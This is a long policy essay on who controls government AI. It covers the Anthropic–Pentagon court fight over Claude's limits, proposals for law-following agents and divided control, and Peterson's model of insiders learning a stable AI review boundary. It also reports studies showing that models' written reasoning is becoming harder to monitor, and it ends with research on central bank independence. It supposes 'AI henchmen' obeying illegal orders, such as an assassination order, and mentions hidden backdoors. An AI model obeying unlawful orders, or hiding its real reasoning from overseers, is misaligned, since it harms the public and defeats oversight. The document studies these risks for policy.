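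Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract imposed these limits. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model the department was already running.

In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

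Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns understandable but said the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

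The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have barred a company that used Claude to answer customers' questions from becoming a defense contractor, an example Judge Rita Lin gave in March in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

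Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. It relied on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael described Anthropic as hostile and warned that it might disable Claude during a military operation. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to pause the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, and sided with the government.

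Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also held that the designation went beyond the first statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully see. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's continuing talks about using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. She also said the department was free to buy its AI from someone else.

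On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government under the second statute, a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. That law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the judges' answer that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot stay on an old version forever. The judges also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

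Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering deceptive, subversive acts, not limits that a supplier states openly and enforces. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. The CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

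The rulings conflict partly because they involved different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the one in her case. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin saw the action as punishment for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw it as a customer rejecting a seller's terms.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, Lin had set aside one designation, and the other still kept Claude out of the department's supply chain.

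### Who gets to decide?

Trump said that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the future of the armed forces. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer (2026) made the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He wrote that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

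Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe, and Amodei offered to help the department switch to another vendor. The company's supporters included former civilian heads of the armed services and 149 former judges, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

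The government's strongest evidence, if accurate, is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to phone the company in real time for an exception to either limit. An officer under attack should not have to wait for a company's permission, and Hamilton's argument applies directly here. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic sought any part in operational decisions beyond the two limits themselves.

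The accountability argument does, I think, justify the government in refusing Anthropic's terms and buying elsewhere.

The case for elected control gives much less support to the wider penalties. Voters elect Congress as well as the president, and the judges disagreed about whether Congress gave the defense secretary power to blacklist a supplier over a contract term. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

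Congress could also settle the original dispute by passing a law that permits or forbids the two uses. That would address the complaint about unelected executives without leaving the decision to one elected official. Transformer made a similar argument in the spring, when the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. It argued that companies should not decide alone how such models are used, but that the White House was improvising without specific legal authority.

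### Whether voters can see and remove

The main reply to the accountability argument is that it holds only if voters can see what a leader did and can still remove the leader. Hamilton relied on the same conditions in Federalist 70, where he wrote that the public's safeguards were the pressure of opinion and the chance to discover misconduct easily and clearly, so that people could remove or punish whoever was responsible.

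State AI makes it harder for the public to find out what the government is doing, because the public inventory omits military and intelligence uses and a search done by software involves few people who might talk to a reporter. Americans heard about the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons largely because a supplier objected and the disagreement reached the press. In his memo, Michael counted that publicity against the supplier.

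Removal by voters is also less certain than the argument suggests. Much of Federalist 72 argues that presidents should be allowed to run again because the hope of re-election encourages good behavior. Since 1951 the Constitution has barred anyone from being elected president more than twice, so Trump cannot lawfully seek another term. South Korean presidents serve a single term, and Yoon was halfway through his when he declared martial law. Legislators and judges removed him, and the public voted only afterward. Even a leader who can run again faces a single vote on their whole record, so an abuse that hurts 1% of the population may lose them very little support.

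Defenders reasonably reply that intelligence work is secret whoever is in charge, so a board approving classified searches would also work in secret, and voters could not remove its members. Legislatures can impeach a president or bring down a prime minister between elections, and a president who cannot run again usually still wants the party to win. The majority in *Slaughter* said that agencies freed from the president's control often just become more subservient to Congress. Defenders would address hidden misconduct through better inspection by legislators, courts and auditors, and leave command with elected leaders.

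Some defenders of elected control would add that a leader willing to ignore an election would also ignore a board. That may be true of a coup, but many leaders who abuse power want to look lawful, and a legal veto can stop them. The argument that inspection can inform voters is stronger, but even it seems to require at least one official whom the incumbent cannot easily remove, because an auditor whom the president can dismiss for reading the logs will not tell voters much.

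## The case for dividing control and building legal limits into the systems

An elected president and a board that no president can dismiss share a weakness, because whoever captures either one gains everything it controls. Some writers on state AI therefore want no single holder, elected or not, to have enough control to misuse the systems alone. Most of them would both divide control among several suppliers, commanders, legislators and judges, and build limits into the systems so that an AI agent refuses an illegal order whoever gives it.

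### Why AI favors the executive

The research agenda that Cullen O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter set out in Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive against Congress and the courts unless someone acts to prevent it. Most wealth today consists of human skill, which is spread across millions of people and hard for anyone to command. Data centers and model weights are much easier to control from one place. A president can decide quickly how to use them, while Congress has to get hundreds of members to agree. The executive also has more work to give to AI.

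Besides the loss of reluctant officials, they worry that AI will leak less than people do and act too fast for courts to intervene. The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden exposed because soldiers or employees spoke up. Engineers will build government AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial work. Courts protect people best by ordering the government to stop before it does much harm. If software finishes the job before a judge has read the complaint, the victims can only sue for compensation, which is hard to win from the federal government.

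### Spreading the levers

Forethought wants rules limiting how much autonomous force any one person may command. Suppose a law let an officer direct at most 500 armed drones. A plot that needed 10,000 would then need 20 officers, any of whom could refuse or report it. This would restore some of the dependence on other people that obedient machines remove. But the president commands all 20 officers, so the limit would also have to apply to everyone above them and be built into the drones' access credentials. Forethought also suggests geofencing, which stops a weapon from working outside a set area, and requiring several people to authorize some uses.

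Using several suppliers divides control only if a search depends on several of them at once, which the law would have to require. The White House's June memorandum instead concentrates control, because it lets agencies replace any supplier that refuses. Under a divided system, one company's model might run the search while a second company checked each query and a third kept the log. Any of them could then block or expose misuse, but a failure at any of them could also halt a lawful search.

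Forethought is also concerned about a future government-led AI project, which officials would probably design in a hurry during a crisis. It wants a template written beforehand, with outside audits, guarantees that no single company controls the whole system, and sunset clauses, which end a program on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

Its proposals for oversight depend on requiring agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and treat them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious entries to a congressional committee or to a court like the one that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance. The Lawfare agenda asks whether designers could also build systems that update committees in real time, report abuses to Congress unprompted, or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. It also asks whether a separate AI could audit the executive's systems without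 revealing secrets to the auditors. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would work in a classified setting.

A committee with a few dozen staff can't read the logs of a system that runs a million queries a day. Forethought therefore wants legislators and judges to have their own AI tools, along with training, technical fellows and a revived Office of Technology Assessment, the expert body that Congress closed in 1995. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter suggest that the courts' tools may need to improve faster than the executive's to keep the branches in balance.

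This arrangement has an advantage over an insulated board because voters choose many of the people doing the checking. But it depends on those people wanting to check, and the same three scholars concede that party loyalty drives Congress more than any wish to defend its own powers. Forethought is optimistic partly because different parties may control Congress and the presidency. In Britain, where the government usually controls Parliament, opening the logs would do little unless opposition members could read them too. For the United States, Forethought recommends attaching new rules to the defense and intelligence bills that legislators have to pass every year.

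*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes spreading power more widely, with checks and balances among the people, the state, businesses and AI itself. It counts some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society because of what they do, without treating them as persons. That label fits state AI badly. A system can't check an agency that can rewrite the system's instructions unless its training makes it refuse some instructions and the agency can't easily undo that training.

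### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building legal limits into AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert. A law-following agent is loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. The paper calls the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would do that person more harm than good.

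AI henchmen in government could also leave their victims without a legal remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The statute allows suits only against a "person", some states have near-total immunity from suits, and the medical staff honestly believed the note.

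O'Keefe and colleagues think engineers no longer need to translate a few legal rules into computer code, as earlier writers mostly imagined, because language models can read statutes and judgments as they stand and look up changes. They also prefer law to a list of moral values because an elected legislature made the law, people broadly agree on where to find it, and courts exist to settle disputes about what it means.

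They want agents to obey the core of criminal law, the constitution and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), but not every law. Those laws matter far more than the rule against jaywalking, and strict obedience to everything could make an agent useless. They do not specify which other laws agents should obey. They also leave open how to apply laws that depend on what someone intended or knew, since it is disputed whether AI systems have mental states.

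Proponents of building legal limits into AI systems would let government agencies deploy only agents that had reached a minimum score on a test. They think lawsuits after the event are too weak, mainly because officials and the state have many immunities. Courts could also cancel directives that came from an AI henchman. Chip makers might build hardware that runs only certified agents, and Congress could require the government to use it.

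O'Keefe and colleagues were skeptical of barring AI agents from government altogether. A ban would deny citizens better services, deprive officials of trusted AI they may need to supervise other AI, and leave the government facing rivals that use AI agents. The same concerns count against a slow testing regime, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe the risk of delaying adoption as perhaps the most significant objection to their plan.

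### An order to kill and an order to buy data

One of their scenarios shows the proposal at its strongest. In 2032, President Palmer is losing a close race for re-election to Senator Stephens, and she secretly uses an AI adviser to order a team of military AI agents to assassinate him. No human has to approve the order, because the adviser can pass her orders straight down the chain of command. This arrangement was meant for a crisis in which she cannot reach the defense secretary.

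A law-following team would refuse the order because the killing would be murder under military law and the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians. Palmer might argue that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Trump v. United States* makes her immune from prosecution, but even if she were right, the order would still be unlawful. Any sensible list of core laws includes the law against murder, and the order is so clearly illegal that the agents' method of handling doubt wouldn't matter.

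Most abuses would look more like this invented example. A security agency orders its AI system to buy six months of phone location data on everyone who attended any of three protests, and to list those who went to all three. US police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one, and lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution allows it. Forethought wants Congress to close this "data broker loophole".

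Any list of core laws would include the constitution, so the system has to decide whether the purchase would violate it. It could rely on its own reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent might then reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that acting on them could destabilize the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, so the agent could not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. Federal judges already do something similar when they predict how a state's highest court would interpret state law.

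Suppose the system estimates a 40% chance that a court would find the purchase illegal. It will buy the data if it may do anything that is probably legal, but refuse if it may take no more than a 10% legal risk. O'Keefe and colleagues think the right limit on this risk is probably not zero, because the law is often uncertain and legal systems need some disobedience to develop. In contested cases, then, whoever sets the limit has more influence than whoever writes the list of laws.

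The agent may also be predicting a ruling that no court will ever make. People whose movement data the agency bought would probably never find out, so they could not sue. Courts never rule on many of the rules that bind the executive, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could hardly apply the prediction method to those rules.

### Who can change the rules?

Congress writes the statutes, but the president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If that office had declared it lawful to buy location data, a system that deferred to it would buy the data, so the strength of the limit would depend on the independence of the president's lawyers. A system that did not defer would be rejecting the president's reading of the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the Constitution allows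 Congress to require that.

Giving judges the final say creates a different danger. If one trial judge's ruling immediately changed how every government AI agent in the country behaved, that judge would have extraordinary power, and an honest mistake would take effect everywhere at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of trial judges, drawn at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law governing these agents first. Congress already sends some election cases to three-judge panels because rulings in those cases need unusually broad public acceptance.

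More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on such questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their ideas without trying to state a consensus.

Engineers also have power, because they turn the statutes into trained behavior, and an agency that held the weights could train that behavior out again. Built-in limits therefore depend on divided control and can't replace it. A law-following system restrains an incumbent only if someone outside the agency tests the version actually in use and can stop the agency from swapping it for another. The Lawfare agenda raises a version of this problem when it asks how Congress could be confident that a system has no hidden backdoor.

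They also don't prevent abuses that are legal, and democracies often erode through such abuses. An incumbent with a majority can change the law, and one without a majority can look for harmful actions that existing law arguably allows.

### Peterson's model of political turnover

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, turns this worry into a mathematical model. It is the strongest objection to relying on legal checks inside state AI, because it implies that such checks can help the kind of leader they are meant to stop. The model has three stages:

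1. Legislators and agencies set up safeguards such as access controls, independent review and quick remedies. These take years to build.
2. Under pressure to cut costs and delays, institutions adopt AI-assisted administration. They choose how many decisions it will cover and how standardized its checks will be.
3. A new executive inherits all of this. With some probability the new leader is an autocrat, who may break the rules openly or try to weaken democracy while appearing to follow them.

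In the model, some government actions are clearly allowed, some are clearly forbidden, and the rest are contested. An AI check on a contested action produces something like a probability that the action complies with the law. An agency can't act on a probability alone, so it adopts thresholds and documentation rules that turn each result into "pass" or "flag". Peterson calls the resulting boundary the "alignment surface". It is a practical screen, and a court could later disagree with it.

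Auditors want this boundary to be stable, so that similar cases get similar answers and officials can defend them. But people inside the government can learn a stable boundary. Human officials judge cases differently, so what one approves is a poor guide to what the next will approve. A standardized system gives the same answer every time, so a new government that sees enough of its answers will learn which contested actions the system approves.

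Peterson calls the autocrat's success by this route "within-form" erosion, and in the simplest version of the model its probability is

p = 1 − e^−(μ₀ + ηxs)

Here x is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and s, between 0 and 1, measures how standardized the review is. The risk that would exist without the system is μ₀, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit the system. Better safeguards lower η. Because x and s are multiplied, standardization does little harm in a small system and much more in a large one.

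The threshold for exploitation is the share of decisions, x, at which the risk reaches a level that seems intolerable. If that level is a 50% chance of success, and with the invented values μ₀ = 0.1, η = 2 and s = 0.8, the system crosses the threshold when it covers about 37% of decisions. If better safeguards halve η, it can cover about 74% before reaching the same risk. An agency that expanded coverage from 35% to 40% would cross the first threshold but see only a routine efficiency measure, and no single step would look like a change to the constitution.

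### When better auditing comes with more standardization

Peterson then adds open abuse, which succeeds with probability F₀. Democracy fails if either route succeeds, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − F₀)(1 − p). Reforms that make administration more "codified", in Peterson's term, usually improve auditing and increase standardization. Better auditing lowers F₀ because overseers can detect and reverse blatant violations, but more standardization raises p.

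The table uses invented numbers to show how the two effects combine. It assumes that AI-assisted review covers half of all decisions, and it keeps μ₀ and η at their earlier values. It also follows Peterson in assuming that early improvements in auditing prevent more open abuses than later ones.

| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Within-form erosion succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
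| None | 80% | 10% | 82% |
| Half | 30% | 45% | 62% |
| Full | 20% | 67% | 73% |

The first half of the reform makes the country much safer, but the second half makes it more dangerous because little open abuse is left to prevent while the boundary keeps getting easier to learn. In this model, improving auditing without further standardization always lowers the total risk, and doing so in the second half would have lowered it again, to 56%.

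Agencies that automate most of their work also tend to rely more on fixed rules, because they have too few human reviewers. A small system can send every doubtful case to a reviewer, but a system that handles most of an agency's work would send more cases than reviewers could handle, so the agency has to settle more of them by rule. Peterson also finds that temporary pressure, such as a budget crisis, can do lasting damage. When the pressure passes, a later democratic government may decide that fully rebuilding the system isn't worth it and repair only part of it.

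Peterson's argument is purely theoretical. The result depends on auditing having diminishing returns and on standardization leaving plenty of contested cases. Peterson acknowledges that the reversal could disappear if clearer rules settled doubtful questions fast enough. The model also assumes that the officials who adopt the system act in good faith, and that open abuse and within-form erosion work separately. Peterson thinks relaxing these two assumptions would increase the danger. The model predicts that, after a change of government, actions that pass official review but provoke public dispute should be more common where AI review is broad and standardized. Researchers could test this prediction, but no such test has yet appeared.

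If the model is roughly right, it affects the parts of this program differently. Opening logs to legislators and courts remains a good idea because it is a form of auditing. A law-following agent would still refuse to assassinate a senator, which is clearly forbidden. But the legality of the order to buy location data is contested, and in such cases one agent applying one legal standard across the whole government would give a new incumbent a very stable boundary to learn.

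Peterson's remedies, which are close to divided control, include limiting how often political officials can put proposals through the review, separating the people who run the review from those who carry out policy, and giving courts or other bodies the means to reverse bad decisions quickly. Using several suppliers may help less than it seems to, because their models often share training data, tools and methods. Researchers have found that some weaknesses in one company's model also appear in another's.

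### What logs can still reveal

Forethought is hopeful about auditing partly because current AI models often write out their reasoning before they act. An overseer can then read why a system did something as well as what it did. In principle, this makes AI systems easier to audit than people, who rarely leave such a record.

This advantage is shrinking. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests the most capable models before their release. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence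 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that make written reasoning less informative. One is solving problems without writing the reasoning down, which improves as models get better at predicting text, their basic training task. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which some later stages of training can strengthen. Both are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI's researchers concluded from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

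For state AI, the loss is greatest where legality depends on purpose. In the protest example, an overseer could still see from a log of actions that the system bought the location data and produced a list of names. But if the agency then investigated only some of the people listed, the overseer could not tell from written reasoning that omits the real grounds whether the system had picked them for a lawful reason or for their politics. Such reasoning would also be weak evidence of whether an agent that passed its law-following test was behaving the same way in use.

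Legislators could refuse to buy systems whose reasoning nobody can check. Winter (2026) argues more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny. This purchasing rule would require governments to forgo some of the most capable models, which armies and intelligence agencies will be reluctant to do.

Overseers can also collect evidence that does not come from the model. A database can keep its own record of every query, a data center can record which jobs used its chips, and a data broker has invoices. Records held outside the agency will show, for example, that it searched 40,000 people's tax returns, though perhaps not how the system chose those people.

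## Whether formal independence constrains politicians

An outside record-keeper, or a board that countersigns searches, restrains an incumbent only if the rules protecting it hold when the incumbent has a strong reason to break them. Nobody has measured this for state AI systems, because most of the proposed bodies don't exist yet. Economists have been measuring it for central banks since the late 1970s, and political scientists have done similar but less extensive work on regulators, courts and election commissions.

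### Turning a statute into a number

Much of this research builds on an index from *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored 16 features of the central bank laws of up to 72 countries, each from 0 to 1, for each decade from the 1950s to the 1980s. A higher score means the law gives the bank more freedom to keep prices stable.

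| Part of the law | Share of the index | What earns the top score |
|---|---|---|
| The governor | 20% | A term of more than eight years, appointment by the bank's own board, no provision for dismissal, no other government post |
| Making policy | 15% | The bank sets policy alone and has the last word in a conflict |
| Objectives | 15% | Stable prices are the main or only goal, and the bank can insist on them |
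| Lending to the government | 50% | The bank may not lend to the government |

A hypothetical law gives the governor a six-year term (0.75), lets the legislature choose the governor (0.50), allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and bars the governor from other government posts (1.00). These scores average 0.77, which adds about 0.15 to the bank's total. If the president could instead appoint the governor for four years and dismiss them at will, this part would add about 0.06. A well-protected governor and an exposed one therefore differ by less than a tenth of the scale. Half of the index depends on whether the government can borrow from its own central bank, because a government that can will be tempted to pay its bills with new money.

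In the 1980s West Germany scored 0.69, the United States 0.48 and Japan 0.18.

Argentina shows why Cukierman and colleagues didn't measure central bank independence by law alone. Its statute gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989 the average governor lasted about a year. Argentina still scored 0.40 for legal independence in the 1980s, above the median.

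Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. If governors change more often than governments, each one depends on whoever is in power and has little reason to plan beyond the next election. They estimated that this becomes a danger at about one change every four or five years. Low turnover does not necessarily indicate independence, because an obedient governor can stay for decades. Iceland changed governors once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of the industrial countries in the sample.

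A questionnaire sent to monetary specialists provided another measure of actual independence, with usable answers for 23 countries. The legal scores, turnover rates and questionnaire answers were only weakly correlated with one another. Even the legal length of a central bank governor's term explained very little of how long governors stayed in office.

### What the scores predict

Among industrial countries, those with more legal independence had lower inflation. The estimates associate a rise in the legal score from 0.2 to 0.7, roughly the difference between Japan's law and West Germany's, with inflation about three percentage points lower. Among developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but turnover of central bank governors predicted it strongly. The estimates imply inflation of 11% in a country that changed governors every five years and about 48% in one that changed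 them every year.

Cukierman and colleagues then split the legal score into its parts. In the industrial countries, the limits on lending accounted for the whole result. The rules on appointing and dismissing the governor, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives had no detectable additional effect.

This finding weakens the case for insulating state AI mainly through long terms and for-cause removal. Those rules protect an official who may still give in to pressure, whereas a lending limit blocks a loan to the government even if the central bank governor wants to make it. But the sample was small, and laws with one of these provisions tend to have the others, which makes their effects hard to separate. The finding therefore does not establish that protecting the governor is useless.

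### Which came first?

High turnover of central bank governors and high inflation go together, but either could cause the other. A governor who expects to be out within a year may print money when the government asks. Or prices may rise for an unrelated reason, and the government may blame and replace the governor. Economists call this second possibility reverse causation.

Cukierman and colleagues tested whether turnover in one period predicted inflation in the next, and whether inflation predicted later turnover. Each predicted the other, even after they allowed for each country's past record. They concluded that a country can fall into a vicious circle, in which inflation discredits the central bank and a discredited bank can't resist demands that cause more inflation. The pattern appeared in developing countries but not in industrial ones.

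Confounding is a separate problem, because a third factor could cause both central bank independence and low inflation. West Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and may therefore have wanted both a strong central bank and governments that kept prices stable. If so, copying the German statute into a country whose voters did not want those things would achieve little. Japan's experience hints that something like this happens. Its finance ministry was unusually hostile to inflation and had strong influence over the central bank, so Japan had stable prices with hardly any legal independence.

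The most famous study in the field cannot rule out either problem. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) ranked the central banks of 16 rich countries by the average of two earlier legal indices, and compared the ranking with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which ranked highest, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which ranked lowest. Inflation also varied more where politicians had more control. The study found little sign that independence affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so it seemed to have no economic downside.

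Textbooks still print their chart, and sometimes claim more for it than it can support. According to the caption in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, more independent central banks "tend to produce" lower inflation, but the chart's sixteen points can't establish causation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports the critics' reply that a desire for economic stability may lead countries to create independent central banks.

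*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) used the same 16 features to score central bank laws in 192 countries from 1970 to 2023, and found 441 reforms that changed a bank's independence. The countries missing from earlier datasets were mostly developing ones with less independent banks, so earlier work may have overestimated central bank independence worldwide. *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that research on 155 central banks over 50 years, described in a January 2026 European Central Bank blog post, again found that independent banks control inflation better.

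Reverse causation remains a problem even in a larger sample. Romelli found in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* that governments often reform their central banks after a bout of high inflation. Inflation that has just peaked will usually fall with or without the reform, so simply comparing the years before and after makes the reform look more effective than it was.

### Countries where reform makes a difference

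*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) argues that most governments that cause high inflation do so knowingly, because they need money for their supporters and printing it is the easiest way to get it. A law that makes the central bank independent does not remove that need.

Their model has an interest group that pays a politician to distort policy in its favor. The politician cares partly about the group's payments and partly about citizens, because elections and courts make it costly to ignore them. A reform such as central bank independence makes each unit of distortion more troublesome for the politician to supply, so the group has to pay more for it. In simplified form, the amount of distortion the group buys is

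distortion = b − (αc + r) / (1 − α)

or zero if that comes out negative. Here b is the group's gain from the first unit of distortion, c is the harm to citizens from each unit, and r is the extra trouble that the reform creates. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much citizens' welfare counts with the politician, so it stands for the strength of the country's checks. The table uses invented values of b = 10 and c = 6, and a reform that raises r from 0 to 3.

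| Checks on the politician | Distortion before reform | Distortion after reform | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Moderate (α = 0.4) | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Strong (α = 0.7) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reform achieves most when checks on the politician are neither strong nor absent. If they are strong, there is nothing to fix. Without any checks, the politician cares only about the payments, so the group can compensate him or her for the extra trouble and still buy most of what it wants.

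Britain and Zimbabwe are real examples of the two extremes. British inflation was already low when the Bank of England became independent in 1998, so independence could not lower it much. Zimbabwe's 1995 law gave its central bank a separate budget and made stable prices its only objective. President Robert Mugabe later turned to hyperinflation when he ran out of other ways to pay the army and his main supporters.

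To test the idea, Acemoglu and colleagues compared inflation in 52 countries from 1972 to 2005. Forty of these countries had changed their central bank's independence during that period. The researchers grouped countries by how far their constitutions limited the executive, and recorded only whether each country had passed a major reform. They did not use the detailed legal scores, partly because coders disagree about them. A comparison of two leading indices had found serious problems of interpretation in almost a third of the values the two had in common.

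Reform had no statistically clear effect on inflation across all 52 countries, but it did have one in the middle group. Among the countries that had reformed, the estimate for the middle group implies an immediate drop of about 24 percentage points at the sample's average inflation rate of 58%. A few hyperinflations pull that average up, and at the median rate of 8% the implied drop is less than half as large. Countries with strong checks showed no effect.

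The evidence for the other half of the prediction is weaker. Countries with weak checks usually showed no effect either, but there were only eight of them, and in some versions of the test reform lowered their inflation too. Acemoglu and colleagues often couldn't show that the weak and middle groups differed. They also warn that governments chose when to reform and often made other changes at the same time. Argentina tied its currency to the dollar shortly before it made its central bank independent, and either step could have stopped its inflation.

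They found some evidence of what they call a seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose one tool make more use of another. In the middle group, government spending tended to rise after central bank reform. Colombia's central bank became independent in 1991. Three years later Ernesto Samper won the presidency, and it emerged that his campaign had taken money from the Cali drug cartel. Several commentators believed he then spent heavily to avoid impeachment, including on large pay rises for teachers and other public employees. The central bank was tightening at the time, so he couldn't use cheap credit to win political support, as a president had in the 1970s.

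### Who would have to agree to change the law?

A central bank's independence usually rests on an ordinary statute, which the legislature can repeal. If one party controls both the presidency and the legislature, it can change the law quickly, and the bank's governor knows this. If the government depends on a coalition partner, or the opposition controls one chamber, another veto player has to agree. That veto player can block the change simply because it doesn't want to give the president more power, even if it doesn't care about central banking.

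Keefer and Stasavage (2003), in *The limits of delegation*, tested this reasoning on monetary policy. They found that delegating to a central bank increased a government's credibility more where there were several veto players, and that governments there were less likely to replace central bank governors for political reasons. Both effects were stronger when the veto players disagreed more.

This is compatible with the finding that reform does nothing in countries with strong checks, because the two studies measure different things. Veto players make a protective law more likely to survive. They may also have prevented the worst policies before the law passed, in which case inflation will barely change even if the law works. The largest gains will appear in countries where checks are strong enough to defend a law but were too weak to prevent the problem.

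If the argument is right, the same statute should constrain politicians less in Britain, where a government with a majority can usually change the law alone, than in a country with frequent coalitions or divided government. British governments have nevertheless left the Bank of England's independence in place since 1998. Such laws evidently last for reasons besides veto players, probably including fear of how the bond market would react.

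### Pressure without a change in the law

Politicians can also pressure a central bank without changing the law. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) used regular country reports from two business-intelligence firms to record each quarter whether politicians were pressing the central bank, what they wanted, and whether the bank gave in. The data cover 118 central banks from 2010. In an average year, about 10% of them faced pressure, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. Binder extended the data into 2019 in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* and found that about 39% of the banks had faced pressure at least once. The true figures may be higher, because analysts miss pressure applied in private.

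Legal independence was almost unrelated to how often central banks came under political pressure. Turkey's central bank scored about 0.9 for legal independence, higher than roughly 90% of other central banks, but faced pressure in 60% of quarters. Binder found less pressure in countries with strong checks and balances and more under nationalist leaders.

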